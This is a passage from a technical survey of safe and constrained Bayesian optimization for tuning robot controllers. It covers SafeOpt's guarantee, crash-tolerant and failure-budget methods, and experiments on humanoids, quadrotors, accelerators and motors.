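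From a poor start, the search may end at a mediocre policy. CRBO uses the upper confidence bound with β = 2 and keeps the uncertainty below γ · sd₀, so the uncertainty bonus cannot exceed 2γ · sd₀, or one prior standard deviation when γ = 0.5. If a better region lies beyond a valley where the predicted return drops by more than that, the search will not enter the valley, because repeating the best known setting scores higher. Ordinary Bayesian optimization allows twice the drop that CRBO does at γ = 0.5, and it can also jump across the valley. Fröhlich and colleagues show CRBO leaving a local optimum and finding the global one in a two-parameter example, but in the basketball task they found that too little exploration could trap a search.

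The starting policy also matters on a real machine because CRBO does not check whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the permitted settings around it may all be dangerous. The pendulum started from a policy that had learned from a stabilizing controller. If it had started with a policy from a less accurate simulator, the same rule could have confined the search to controllers that drop the rod.

Fröhlich and colleagues distinguish caution from safety. SafeOpt, described in a later section, tries only settings predicted to stay above a safety threshold. CRBO has no such threshold and no separate safety measurement. The researchers gave these up partly so that the method could handle many parameters and partly so that engineers could adjust its caution with a single number, γ. They suggest that an engineer could change γ during the search to keep the worst-case return above a chosen minimum,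 but they kept it fixed in every experiment, and such a minimum would still depend on the estimated slope.

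## A damaged humanoid that was allowed a few unsafe trials

*Constrained* Bayesian optimization also measures safety in its trials, which the pendulum's search did not. It fits a second surrogate to these measurements and uses both surrogates to choose the next setting. Only the final setting has to be safe, so the robot may break the limit while it learns. The argument for allowing this is that a failed trial shows where the limit is, and that a search that never goes near the limit may miss the best settings.

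In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) had a simulated iCub humanoid learn to crawl quickly after damage to its joints. A real iCub costs about €250,000, and they consider it too fragile for risky movements. They still allowed some unsafe trials, because methods that try to avoid all of them must start from parameters already known to be safe, which are hard to provide when the damage is unknown.

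### A map of gaits made before the damage

Their method extends Intelligent Trial and Error, which Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. The six-legged robot in that paper had a gait with 36 parameters, and ordinary Bayesian optimization found no working gait in a space that large. Cully and colleagues therefore described each gait by six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and searched among those descriptions instead.

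Before the robot starts work, an algorithm called MAP-Elites uses a simulation of the intact robot to fill a map of gaits. The map has a cell for each possible description of a gait. A description gives each of the robot's six legs one of five values, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm simulates some random gaits and puts each one in its matching cell. Then it repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes the parameters slightly and simulates the result. It stores the new gait in the cell that matches its description if that cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After millions of simulations, the map contained about 13,000 gaits.

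Because each cell keeps its own best gait, the map holds many ways of walking, and some hardly use the leg that later breaks. On the physical robot, leg damage cut the speed of a standard gait from 0.24 to about 0.04 metres per second. Searching the map found gaits with median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second in a median of eight trials, or about a minute.

This procedure does not steer the robot away from harmful gaits. For the iCub, Papaspyros and colleagues added a safety measurement to the map. Four numbers describe how long each arm and leg touches the ground, and a fifth gives the sum of the contact forces, so gentle and rough versions of a similar gait end up in separate cells. The map contained about 1,500 gaits.

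### Correcting the map for the damage

The map gives a speed and a contact force for every gait, but only for an intact robot. A gait that is gentle with four working limbs may throw the body against the floor when a shoulder is locked. The search therefore uses the map's values as the Gaussian process's prior mean and learns how the damaged robot departs from them:

μ(x) = M(x) + kᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

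M(x) is the map's value for gait x, y lists the results measured so far, and m lists the map's values for the gaits that produced them. The vector k and the matrix K contain the kernel's similarities between gaits, and σₙ² is the noise variance. After one trial without noise, the formula reduces to

μ(x) = M(x) + ρ · (y₁ − M(x₁))

where ρ is the correlation between the two gaits' results.

Suppose the limit on the contact force is 100, in invented units. The map predicts 70 for one gait, but the damaged robot measures 110. The map predicts 75 for a similar gait, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. The new prediction for the second gait is 75 + 0.6 × 40 = 99, just under the limit, so one unsafe trial has shown that this gait is doubtful too, without the robot having to try it.

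### A fast, risky gait and a slower, safer one

To choose the next gait, the search multiplies the expected improvement in speed by the probability that the gait is safe:

ECI(x) = EI(x) · P( s(x) ≥ h )

Here s is the contact force with its sign flipped, so that higher is safer. With several limits, the formula multiplies the probabilities together. The rule comes from Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*. Since the surrogate's predictions are Gaussian, both factors have simple formulas:

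EI(x) = (μ − f) Φ(z) + sd · φ(z),  z = (μ − f) / sd

P( s(x) ≥ h ) = Φ( (μₛ − h) / sdₛ )

where f is the best safe speed so far, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The subscript s marks predictions of safety. Suppose the best safe gait so far crawls at 10 centimetres per second, and the search is comparing two others.

| | Fast gait | Slower gait |
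|---|---|---|
| Predicted speed (cm/s) | 20 ± 5 | 14 ± 5 |
| Expected improvement | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Predicted force (limit 100) | 110 ± 10 | 90 ± 10 |
| Probability of being safe | 16% | 84% |
| Score | 1.6 | 3.9 |

The slower gait scores higher, although the fast one has more than twice the predicted improvement. But the rule sets no minimum probability of being safe. If the fast gait's predicted force were 102, its probability of being safe would be 42% and its score 4.2, so the robot would try it even though it would more likely than not exceed the limit.

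### Unsafe trials under four kinds of damage

Papaspyros and colleagues compared this method with the original Intelligent Trial and Error, which maximizes speed alone, and with a version that treats high speed and low contact force as two goals. They simulated a locked shoulder, a locked hip, a locked shoulder with a bent elbow, and a combination of the last two. They ran each method 20 times, with 30 trials per run, and repeated the comparison on four separately generated maps.

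The original method found fast gaits, but a median of about 29 of its 30 trials were unsafe. The gaits it chose in the end were also unsafe. The version with two separate goals still had a median of more than 22 unsafe trials. The constrained method had fewer than 10 unsafe trials with three kinds of damage and 14 with the locked shoulder and bent elbow. It also found the fastest safe gaits, although the difference in speed was not statistically significant for the locked shoulder and bent elbow.

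Papaspyros and colleagues describe this as "only a handful of unsafe trials". That description is generous, because the method could break the limit in up to a third of its trials, and in nearly half with one kind of damage, but the improvement over 29 is large. They chose the force limit after preliminary tests of how force relates to fast crawling, and a looser limit would have made every method look safer.

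The damaged robot was also simulated, so no hardware could break in these tests. Apart from the damage, it presumably matched the simulation that produced the map, whereas a real iCub would also differ from its simulator in friction, weight and other respects. All the compared methods started from a map, so the results do not show how much the simulated safety estimates contributed.

### A repertoire transferred to a real arm

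In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) tested a related method on hardware and measured the effect of each part separately. Their robot arm hits an ice hockey puck, which must slide to a target without coming too close to the table's edge. They sort the stored policies by where the puck stops rather than by how the arm moves, so the same repertoire works for any target. With the iCub's method, a new task would need a new map, which typically takes hours to compute.

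The repertoire also accounts for simulator errors. MAP-Elites simulates each policy under several conditions, such as different amounts of friction between puck and table, and records its worst safety score. Each cell keeps the policy with the best worst-case score. On the real robot, Gaussian processes correct the stored rewards and safety scores after every trial, much as in the iCub study.

But SafeAPT does not let a high expected improvement make up for a low probability of safety. It considers only policies that satisfy

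μₛ(x) − κ · sdₛ(x) ≥ h

and picks the one with the highest expected improvement. In the crawling example, it would reject the gait with a predicted force of 102, however fast it was. If the Gaussian process is accurate, the chance that a permitted trial is unsafe is at most 16% for κ = 1 and 2.3% for κ = 2. That can still add up. At 2.3% per trial, the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 20 is about 37%.

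The table gives the average number of violations per run. Each simulated run had 20 trials, and each real run had 15. In the other simulated tasks, an asteroid lander had to hover at 100 metres without dropping below 40, and a jointed arm had to reach a target while avoiding forbidden regions.

| Method | Lander | Jointed arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
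| No safety corrections from new trials | 2.2 | 0.93 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| Only one simulated condition | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| Constrained BO without a repertoire | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

In simulated hockey, using the simulator's uncorrected safety scores failed badly, even though those scores already assumed the worst of several conditions. With corrections, there was one violation in 15 runs. Preparing for only one condition also led to more violations, so both parts of the method mattered.

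On the real arm, SafeAPT had no violations in 120 trials across eight runs. If those trials were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Its best reward before any violation averaged 0.97 out of 1. Constrained Bayesian optimization without a repertoire also had few violations, but it had to search all 119 parameters directly and reached only 0.43. The stakes were low, since a violation meant the puck came within 10 centimetres of the table's edge, which the researchers had marked with wooden cubes.

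### Trials that end without a score

The iCub and hockey experiments could measure how unsafe a bad trial was, but a robot that falls or shuts down may leave no useful measurement. Researchers call this learning with *crash constraints*, where a successful trial returns a score and a crashed one returns only the fact that it crashed.

In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) worked with Solo, a light four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more current, but if the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards switch off every motor, and the robot lands badly. Nobody knew the current limit in advance, and the researchers measured the current only in successful jumps.

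Their Gaussian process combines both kinds of result. A successful trial gives it a measured value of s(θ), here the current with its sign flipped. A crash tells it only that

s(θ) < h

with every value below h equally compatible with the crash. The model estimates the limit h from the same data, on the assumption that it lies beyond the worst value in any successful trial. If the robot has jumped safely at 95 and 105 amperes, for example, the estimated limit must be above 105. The search then multiplies expected improvement by the probability of success, as in the iCub study. The surrogate for jump height ignores crashes entirely, so nobody has to decide what height a crash is worth.

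Marco and colleagues first tested their method on mathematical functions where half of the search range was unsafe, comparing it with giving each crash a fixed, poor score. With ten parameters, the fixed score led to safe settings in 53% of trials, barely more than choosing at random would. Their method raised this to 78%. With six parameters the gain was small, from 65% to 69%.

On Solo, the search tuned four controller gains over 50 jumps. Ten jumps with high gains ended in crashes. Between the 12th and 34th jumps, the search alternated between high jumps and crashes, then moved to safer settings with lower jumps. The best jump was the 26th, with settings close to ones that caused crashes. When the researchers repeated it ten times, the robot's body reached an average height of 78 centimetres, compared with 65 for the best jump engineers had achieved by hand-tuning. Since the body starts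 at 25 centimetres, it rose about a third further than in the hand-tuned jump.

The model's estimate of the current limit was 112 amperes, and the best jump used about 104. Marco and colleagues argue that if an engineer had guessed too low a limit, the search might have missed the best jumps. This is plausible, but they did not run a more cautious search on the robot, so the experiment cannot show that the crashes were necessary.

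Sometimes a person can recognize a good result but can't write a formula for it. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), a user watches pairs of trials, says which was better, and reports crashes. The program then records every crashed trial as worse than every successful one. On test functions where about half the range counted as a crash, this reduced crashes from 30% of trials to 11%.

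They also used the method to tune backflips with a miniature quadcopter. Three users each ran 15 trials and had two or three crashes. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds including the reset, compared with 25 for a successful one. On a real pendulum, 4 of 20 swing-ups failed, while 8 failed when the program learned only from preferences and 9 when it chose settings at random. With a weight added, the failures were 6, 8 and 12, in the same order. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck.

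### Budgets for failures

None of these methods limits the total number of failures. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, let the engineer allow a fixed number of failures over a fixed number of trials. Their search requires each new setting to be safe with at least probability ρ, and adjusts ρ as it spends the budget. If z is the point where Φ(z) = ρ, the update is

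z ← z + F · (z_safe − z) / b + (z_risk − z) · b / (2t)

F is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures still allowed, and t is the number of trials left. The two targets, z_safe and z_risk, correspond to required probabilities of 99% and 1%.

Suppose ρ is 50% and 50 trials remain. After a success, with five more failures allowed, ρ falls to 45%. After a failure, it rises to 69% if four more are allowed and to 99% if only one more is. When ρ is 50% or below, the search only weights settings by their probability of being safe, as on the iCub. Above 50%, ρ is a strict requirement.

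After the budget of unsafe trials is used up, ρ stays at 99%. If each of 50 further trials has a 1% chance of failing, there is about a 40% chance of at least one more failure. The budget is therefore a target rather than a hard limit, unless the engineer stops the search when it runs out.

In tests on mathematical functions, Marco and colleagues allowed 10 failures in 100 trials. With six parameters, the method completed an average of 90 safe trials, compared with 61 and 68 for two constrained methods that ignored the failure budget and had to stop when it ran out. With ten parameters, the method also ran out of failures early and completed only 28 safe trials, compared with 15 and 16 for the other two. It also found a better controller than the other methods for a simulated cart-pole.

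Counting failures gives minor and severe ones the same weight. In *VABO*, Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) set a budget for the size of violations instead. They tuned a simulated cooling system, in which overheating wears out the compressor but a brief, small excess does little harm. Each violation uses up the square of the number of degrees above the limit, so a budget of 10 allows ten violations of one degree or one of about 3.2 degrees.

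The search tries a new setting only if it is very likely to use no more than an allotted share of the remaining budget. If the Gaussian processes are correct, the engineer can choose these probabilities so that the whole search has, for example, a 90% chance of staying within budget. Over 20 trials, each trial can then have about a 0.5% chance of exceeding its share. In the simulation, the search reduced power use by about 9% in 20 steps with a budget of 10, while ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization exceeded that budget more than tenfold. The budgeted search also improved much faster than a method that tried to avoid all violations.

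### What engineers have used on hardware

The table sorts the 110 hardware studies in the September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues according to these formulations.

| Formulation | What a failed trial returns | What must be safe | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A score, sometimes a fixed penalty | No separate requirement | 57 |
| Constrained | A score and a safety measurement | The final setting | 10 |
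| Crash-tolerant | Only the fact that it failed | The final setting | 5 |
| Safe | A score and a safety measurement | Every trial | 16 |

Three of the crash-tolerant studies, including the one on Solo, also count as constrained, so the two groups together contain 12 different studies. Most of the remaining studies used other extensions, such as settings that depend on the robot's surroundings. The review places SafeAPT among the safe methods. It names only one robotics application of failure budgets, a legged robot that learned to climb.

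About half of the studies used the plain formulation, but their trials could still fail. When a trial failed with the pole-balancing arm from the first section, for example, the experimenters stopped the arm and recorded a penalty.

### When a few failures are acceptable

Menn and colleagues define a crash as unwanted behaviour that may require a reset but leaves the system recoverable. The miniature quadcopter's crashes easily fit this definition, since recovery takes less than a minute. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues give the example of an industrial drill that may break a few bits while it learns to drill faster. In such cases, the owner can estimate and pay the cost of a failure, and compare that cost with the value of a better controller.

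A real iCub is a harder case. If each unsafe trial had a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, ten trials would carry a risk of about 10%, and 29 a risk of about 25%. For a laboratory that owns one €250,000 robot, even 10% may be too much to restore crawling when technicians could repair the joint instead. The same risk could be reasonable if the robot is trapped in a collapsed building and will be lost anyway unless it crawls out, or if the team has several spares.

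This kind of calculation doesn't justify risking a patient or a bystander. An injury may be permanent, and the person hurt may have had no say in how many unsafe trials were allowed and nothing to gain from a faster gait. The safety measurement may also miss the danger. A limit on the total contact force protects the robot's joints, but a force well below it could still crush someone's fingers.

Engineers use plain Bayesian optimization on devices attached to people. Stenger and colleagues list 17 medical applications, including exoskeletons, artificial limbs and nerve stimulation. Eleven used the plain formulation, one used constraints, and none was among the 16 studies that used safe exploration. Participants were not necessarily in danger, because engineers can restrict the range of settings beforehand or build limits into the device. Those precautions have to keep every trial safe, however,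 because the search does nothing to prevent harmful ones.

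## A quadrotor tuned only with settings believed safe

Safe Bayesian optimization grew partly out of a medical problem. Doctors can implant an array of electrodes over an injured spinal cord and stimulate the cord to help the patient recover movement. There are many ways to choose the active electrodes, and some cause pain or set back recovery. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted a search that could improve such a treatment without ever trying a bad configuration. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a safe seed, which is at least one setting known to be safe, and works outwards, trying a new setting only when earlier results imply that it is safe.

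In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) then used a modified version to tune a flying quadrotor, which crashes if its controller becomes unstable.

In the original problem, the return is also the safety measure. The search has to find a setting θ with a high average return J(θ), and every setting it tries must satisfy J(θ) ≥ h. Unlike in the iCub's search, a large expected improvement cannot justify a risky trial.

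### One round of SafeOpt

The engineer supplies a finite list of settings, a GP kernel, the threshold h, the safe seed and the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the return can change. In each round, SafeOpt first computes a confidence interval for every setting, with the bounds

l(θ) = μ(θ) − β · sd(θ),  u(θ) = μ(θ) + β · sd(θ)

It keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from all rounds so far, so an interval can shrink but never widen.

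The lower bounds then determine the safe set. If the return at θ is at least l(θ), it can have dropped by at most L times the distance by the time we reach another setting θ′. SafeOpt therefore certifies θ′ as safe if some setting θ already in the safe set satisfies

l(θ) − L · |θ′ − θ| ≥ h

With a lower bound of 5, a threshold of 3 and L = 4, this certifies every setting within (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 of θ.

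SafeOpt considers two kinds of safe setting for its next trial. A *potential maximizer* might be the best safe setting, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. An *expander* might enlarge the safe set. To find expanders, SafeOpt replaces the lower bound in the formula above with the upper bound and checks whether a trial result that high would certify any new setting. It then runs the maximizer or expander with the widest interval.

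This invented example continues the one above. The list contains settings 0.25 apart, and the lower bound of 5 at θ = 0 has certified the five settings from −0.5 to 0.5.

| θ | Interval for the return | Could be the best | Could enlarge the safe set | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.1 to 4.5 | no | yes | 1.4 |
| −0.25 | 4.0 to 4.8 | no | no | 0.8 |
| 0 | 5.0 to 5.4 | yes | no | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 to 6.0 | yes | yes | 1.4 |
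| 0.5 | 3.6 to 6.8 | yes | yes | 3.2 |

SafeOpt runs the setting at 0.5. If the interval there narrows to between 5.6 and 6.2, the lower bound guarantees that every setting within 0.65 is safe, so 0.75 and 1.0 join the safe set. The setting at 0 can no longer be the best, since its return can't exceed 5.4. If the interval instead narrows to between 3.6 and 3.9, the trial adds nothing to the safe set, and the setting at 0.5 is no longer an expander.

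The expanders matter because the search may have to try mediocre settings before it can safely reach a good one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always runs the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions of two parameters, each with 100 different safe seeds, the simpler rule ended further from the best reachable return on average. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tried low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set. Both rules were very unlikely to try a setting below the threshold, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimization did so repeatedly.

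They also tested the algorithms on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, and the score was the leg muscle activity that the stimulation triggered. Ordinary Bayesian optimization soon chose a configuration below the threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely. In a third test, on film ratings, SafeOpt occasionally recommended a film that the user had rated below the threshold, which can happen because real data need not satisfy the assumptions of the guarantee.

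### The guarantee and why it holds

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the whole run is safe. This is stronger than a limit on the risk of each single trial, such as SafeAPT's. The proof needs all of the following to be true:

- Every setting in the seed is really safe.
- The return changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the engineer knows L.
- The return suits the chosen kernel. Formally, its norm in the kernel's function space, a measure of how rough the function is by that kernel's standards, has a known bound, with B the limit on its square.
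- The measurement noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and it never exceeds a known size.
- The intervals are wide enough, which the proof ensures by setting

β² = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the trial and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about the function.

The first part of the argument is a known result about Gaussian processes. Under the assumptions about the kernel and the noise, this choice of β makes all the intervals correct at once, at every setting and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ.

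The second part is an induction over the rounds. The safe set is safe at the start because it contains only the seed. Suppose it is still safe after some number of rounds, and SafeOpt now adds θ′ because of a setting θ already in the set. Then

J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) − L · |θ′ − θ| ≥ l(θ) − L · |θ′ − θ| ≥ h

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the correct interval, and the third is the test that θ′ had to pass. The new setting is therefore safe too. Every trial is also safe, because SafeOpt only runs settings from the safe set.

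The same theorem also shows that the search makes progress. While the safe set stays the same, repeatedly testing the most uncertain candidates narrows their intervals. Once all the intervals are narrower than a chosen ε, either the safe set grows or nothing more can join it. The list of settings is finite, so the growth has to end, and SafeOpt then returns a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. That setting may be much worse than the best overall, which could lie in another safe region, separated from the first by unsafe settings.

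The guarantee applies to the average return J(θ). Noise can push the measured return of a single trial below h even when the average is above it, so an engineer who needs every trial to stay within a limit has to leave a margin for noise.

The formula for β is also far too cautious to use. With δ = 0.05, γ = 1 and 30 trials, β is about 280, so each interval would extend about 280 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2. The algorithm works the same way with that value, but the theorem no longer applies. Safety then depends on how well the GP describes the machine, which the stress test in the next section examines.

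### Certifying settings without a Lipschitz constant

L is as hard to estimate for SafeOpt as it was for the inverted pendulum's worst-case bound, and if engineers guess high to be careful, the safe set hardly grows. Sui and colleagues had already mentioned that SafeOpt could certify settings from the confidence intervals alone. Berkenkamp and colleagues built their version on this idea. A setting is safe if its own lower bound satisfies

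l(θ) ≥ h

To decide whether a safe setting is an expander, the program adds an imaginary trial result at that setting, equal to the upper bound, to the GP and checks whether any setting outside the safe set would then pass the test. Unlike the original safe set, this safe set can shrink, because a trial result lower than predicted lowers the predictions for nearby settings.

We can work out how far the safe set reaches after one trial. Suppose the GP's prior mean equals the threshold, as it did on the quadrotor, and the trial measured a return y above the threshold, without noise. With the squared exponential kernel, the prediction and its uncertainty at distance r depend only on the correlation ρ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), and the test becomes

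ρ · y − β · sd₀ · √(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0

Solving for the distance gives

r = ℓ √( ln( 1 + (y / (β · sd₀))² ) )

where ℓ is the kernel's length scale and sd₀ its prior standard deviation. With β = 2, a start one prior standard deviation above the threshold certifies settings within 0.47ℓ, and a start two standard deviations above it certifies settings within 0.83ℓ. The cautious search on the inverted pendulum allowed the same distance whatever the first trial scored. Here a start exactly at the threshold certifies nothing but itself.

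The length scale now determines how far the search steps, as L did before. If the engineer doubles it, the search steps twice as far on the same evidence.

### Thirty flights

The quadrotor was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a light consumer model. The search tuned the controller for one horizontal direction, which computes the desired tilt of the body as

tilt = k₁ · (position − target) + k₂ · speed

The manufacturer's software turned the tilt into motor commands, and the researchers did not know how it worked. Separate controllers held the other directions steady, and overhead cameras tracked the drone.

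In each trial the drone had to move one metre to a new target, and the program scored the first five seconds. It squared the position error, speed, tilt, rate of rotation and control effort, and the return was the negative of their weighted sum. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the threshold below the starting controller's return by 5% of that return's absolute value. They explain that without a margin the algorithm could not certify any neighbouring settings.

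They had no separate measure of danger. They reasoned that an unstable controller would score much worse than a stable one over a long enough trial, so a controller above the threshold was probably stable. The threshold was also strict, because it was so close to the starting return that a controller could fall below it just by being a little slower than the first one.

The search could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. Trying them all would have taken about 14 hours of flight. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to crash the drone. The drone flew poorly with the starting gains of −0.4 and −0.4, and lower gains made it unstable, so there were unsafe settings both above and below the starting point.

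The search ran for 30 flights, and none scored below the threshold. The first few flights used gains close to the starting ones, while the GP learned what was safe there. The next flights tried gains that were further apart and expanded the safe set. The last ones used gains close to the best ones. The final controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly, though the study gives no figure for the improvement.

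Thirty flights without a failure are limited evidence of safety, since a search that failed on average in one flight out of 20 would still have about a 21% chance of the same result.

Berkenkamp and colleagues did not test ordinary Bayesian optimization on the quadrotor. They argue that it would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the GP was most uncertain, and that this controller is unstable. The general point is sound, but the example depends on their choices. They chose to include gains that crash the quadrotor in the search range, and say that in practice an engineer would leave them out. Their short length scale of 0.05 also made the GP almost equally uncertain about every setting far from the start, so ordinary Bayesian optimization would have picked 0.1 for both gains by only a tiny margin.

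### Several limits at once

A threshold on the return cannot cover every danger. A drone might reach its target quickly by flying faster than the room allows, for example. The same researchers therefore extended SafeOpt in 2016 to several safety functions. Each function sᵢ has its own surrogate and its own threshold hᵢ, and a setting is safe only if

lᵢ(θ) ≥ hᵢ for every i

One failed test excludes a setting, however well it does on the others. The search still looks for maximizers of the return, but it now uses the safety functions to find expanders.

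The functions may have different units, such as metres and amperes, so the program can't directly compare the widths of their intervals to find the most uncertain setting. The SafeOpt software package can rescale the uncertainties to make them comparable.

Each extra limit also adds a prediction that can be wrong. Even with an accurate GP, β = 2 allows a 2.3% risk for one limit, which can grow to nearly 7% for three, so a search with more limits needs wider intervals to be equally safe.

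The researchers again tested the method on a quadrotor, with both linear and nonlinear control laws. In one experiment they gave the surrogates the flying speed as an extra input. Results at one speed then helped predict which settings were safe at another, so the search did not have to restart from a single safe setting.

### The cost of more parameters

The quadrotor's 10,000 combinations came from 100 values for each of two gains. The same grid would have 100 million combinations with four gains and a trillion with six. Finding expanders takes the most computation, because the version without a Lipschitz constant has to update the GP with a hypothetical result for each safe setting it checks. To save time on the quadrotor, the program checked settings in order of uncertainty and stopped at the first expander it found.

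Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, measured this computing time on an industrial positioning stage that moves parts with sub-micrometre precision. They tuned four gains with limits on vibration and average position error. A trial lasted only 1.2 seconds, but SafeOpt's computing time on a grid rose from about 10 seconds per round to 20 minutes. They stopped the search after 50 rounds and about four hours.

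Their own version replaces the grid with ordinary numerical optimization. To choose the next trial, a solver searches the surrogate for the most uncertain maximizer and the most uncertain expander. To find expanders quickly, it starts from a safe setting paired with the nearest setting outside the safe set. This version completed 100 rounds in 37 minutes. Its best gains produced about a sixth of the average position error of those from the grid search, and less than half that of the manufacturer's automatic tuner. The grid search did worse than the tuner, which took only two minutes.

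An earlier replacement for the grid, from 2017, uses *particle swarms*. A swarm is a group of candidate settings that move around the parameter range, each drawn towards the best settings that it and the others have found. The particles move only on the computer, and the machine runs only the setting that the swarms select. Zagorowska and colleagues note that the swarms need adjustment before they work well. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also avoids a grid, and runs the safe setting whose result should be the most informative.

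### Line searches on a particle accelerator

These methods reduce the computing, but the search space still grows with every parameter. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, faced this problem at SwissFEL, a Swiss machine that accelerates electrons to produce short, bright X-ray pulses. Its operators regularly retune many parameters to strengthen the pulses, and must keep the loss of electrons from the beam below a limit. Kirschner and colleagues consider SafeOpt hard to apply with more than three parameters because of its grid.

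The LineBO method draws a straight line through the best setting found so far, often in a random direction, and runs SafeOpt only along that line. It then draws another line through the new best setting. SafeOpt has to consider only a short list of settings on each line, however many parameters there are, and each line always contains a setting already believed to be safe. All the lines share one GP, so the results from one help with the next.

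How fast this works depends on the shape of the return. With 40 parameters, near an optimum shaped like an evenly curved bowl, a random line should remove at least a fortieth of the remaining gap on average, so about 27 lines halve it. Far from an optimum, progress depends on how many directions affect the return. By the bound that Kirschner and colleagues prove, halving the error multiplies the number of lines needed by four if five directions matter, and by about 1,000 if 21 do.

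LineBO tuned up to 40 parameters at SwissFEL while respecting the safety limits. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports further tuning experiments there and at HIPA, a proton accelerator. Accelerators suit the method unusually well because a measurement takes less than a second, so the search can make hundreds of them.

### Adding up the effects of single gains

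A third approach assumes more about the machine so that each trial teaches the surrogate more. An *additive* model treats the return as a sum of simpler functions, such as one for each gain:

J(θ) = f₁(θ₁) + f₂(θ₂) + …

Suppose the return is 10 when two gains are both 0. Raising only the first gain to 1 gives 13, and raising only the second gives 12. The additive model predicts 15 with both at 1, without a trial at that setting. This saves trials when the gains act separately. But if the two high gains together make the quadrotor oscillate, the model may classify a dangerous setting as safe. Engineers can add terms for pairs or larger groups of gains to capture such interactions, but these terms must also be learned.

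*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used such a model in a method called SafeCtrlBO. The method also follows StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). StageOpt first enlarges the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it, whereas SafeOpt mixes the two. In the first stage, SafeCtrlBO runs the most uncertain setting at the edge of the safe set instead of searching for expanders.

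Each method tuned six gains on a real electric motor in five runs of 100 trials. The score rewarded reaching the target speed quickly and accurately.

| Method | Best score | Limits broken in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 11.7 | – |
| LineBO (three variants) | 12.2 to 14.7 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| SafeOpt with particle swarms | 21.4 | 39 |
| StageOpt with particle swarms | 23.7 | 61 |
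| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |

LineBO looks safest, but it monitored only the limit on the score, while the other methods also had limits on the final speed error and the energy of the control signal. It also made little progress in 100 trials, far fewer than it was designed for.

SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, although its additive structure may not be the only reason. Its model included interactions among all six gains, which weakens the theoretical advantage of adding up simple effects. The shortcut for expanders cut the time per round from about 48 to 28 seconds.

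In simulations by Wang and colleagues, none of the safe methods broke a limit. On the real motor, SafeCtrlBO did so 39 times, mostly while it was enlarging the safe set. They say that most of these cases were slow or inaccurate responses, and that the method never broke the limit on signal energy, which protects the hardware. That matters for the motor, but the algorithm tests all three limits in the same way. It crossed the harmless ones in up to 8% of trials, either because its intervals were too narrow for the real motor or because noise pushed borderline results over the limit. Either would be worrying if crossing the limit meant that a drone hit the ground. Wang and colleagues advise against using safe Bayesian optimization as the only protection on a machine such as a drone.

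## A stress test in which the safety guarantee failed

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if β, which sets the width of the confidence intervals, follows the theorem's formula. The quadrotor search set β to a constant 2, and other groups have used 3 or 4. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that they know of no implementation that followed the formula, and they infer that even the original SafeOpt experiments used a rule of thumb. To find out whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt many thousands of times on artificial functions, where an unsafe trial does no damage.

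### Why a fixed β voids the guarantee

If the machine's return function were drawn at random from the GP's prior, an interval with β = 2 would contain the true return at any one setting about 95% of the time. But the guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once, because a single wrong lower bound can put an unsafe setting in the safe set.

The machine also has one fixed return function, and only the noise changes from run to run. If that function has a sharp drop that is very unlikely under the GP, the intervals may miss the drop in nearly every run, so the 95% figure does not apply.

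SafeOpt's safety proof relies on the confidence intervals containing the true function with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody has established this for a fixed β, so the search may still be safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

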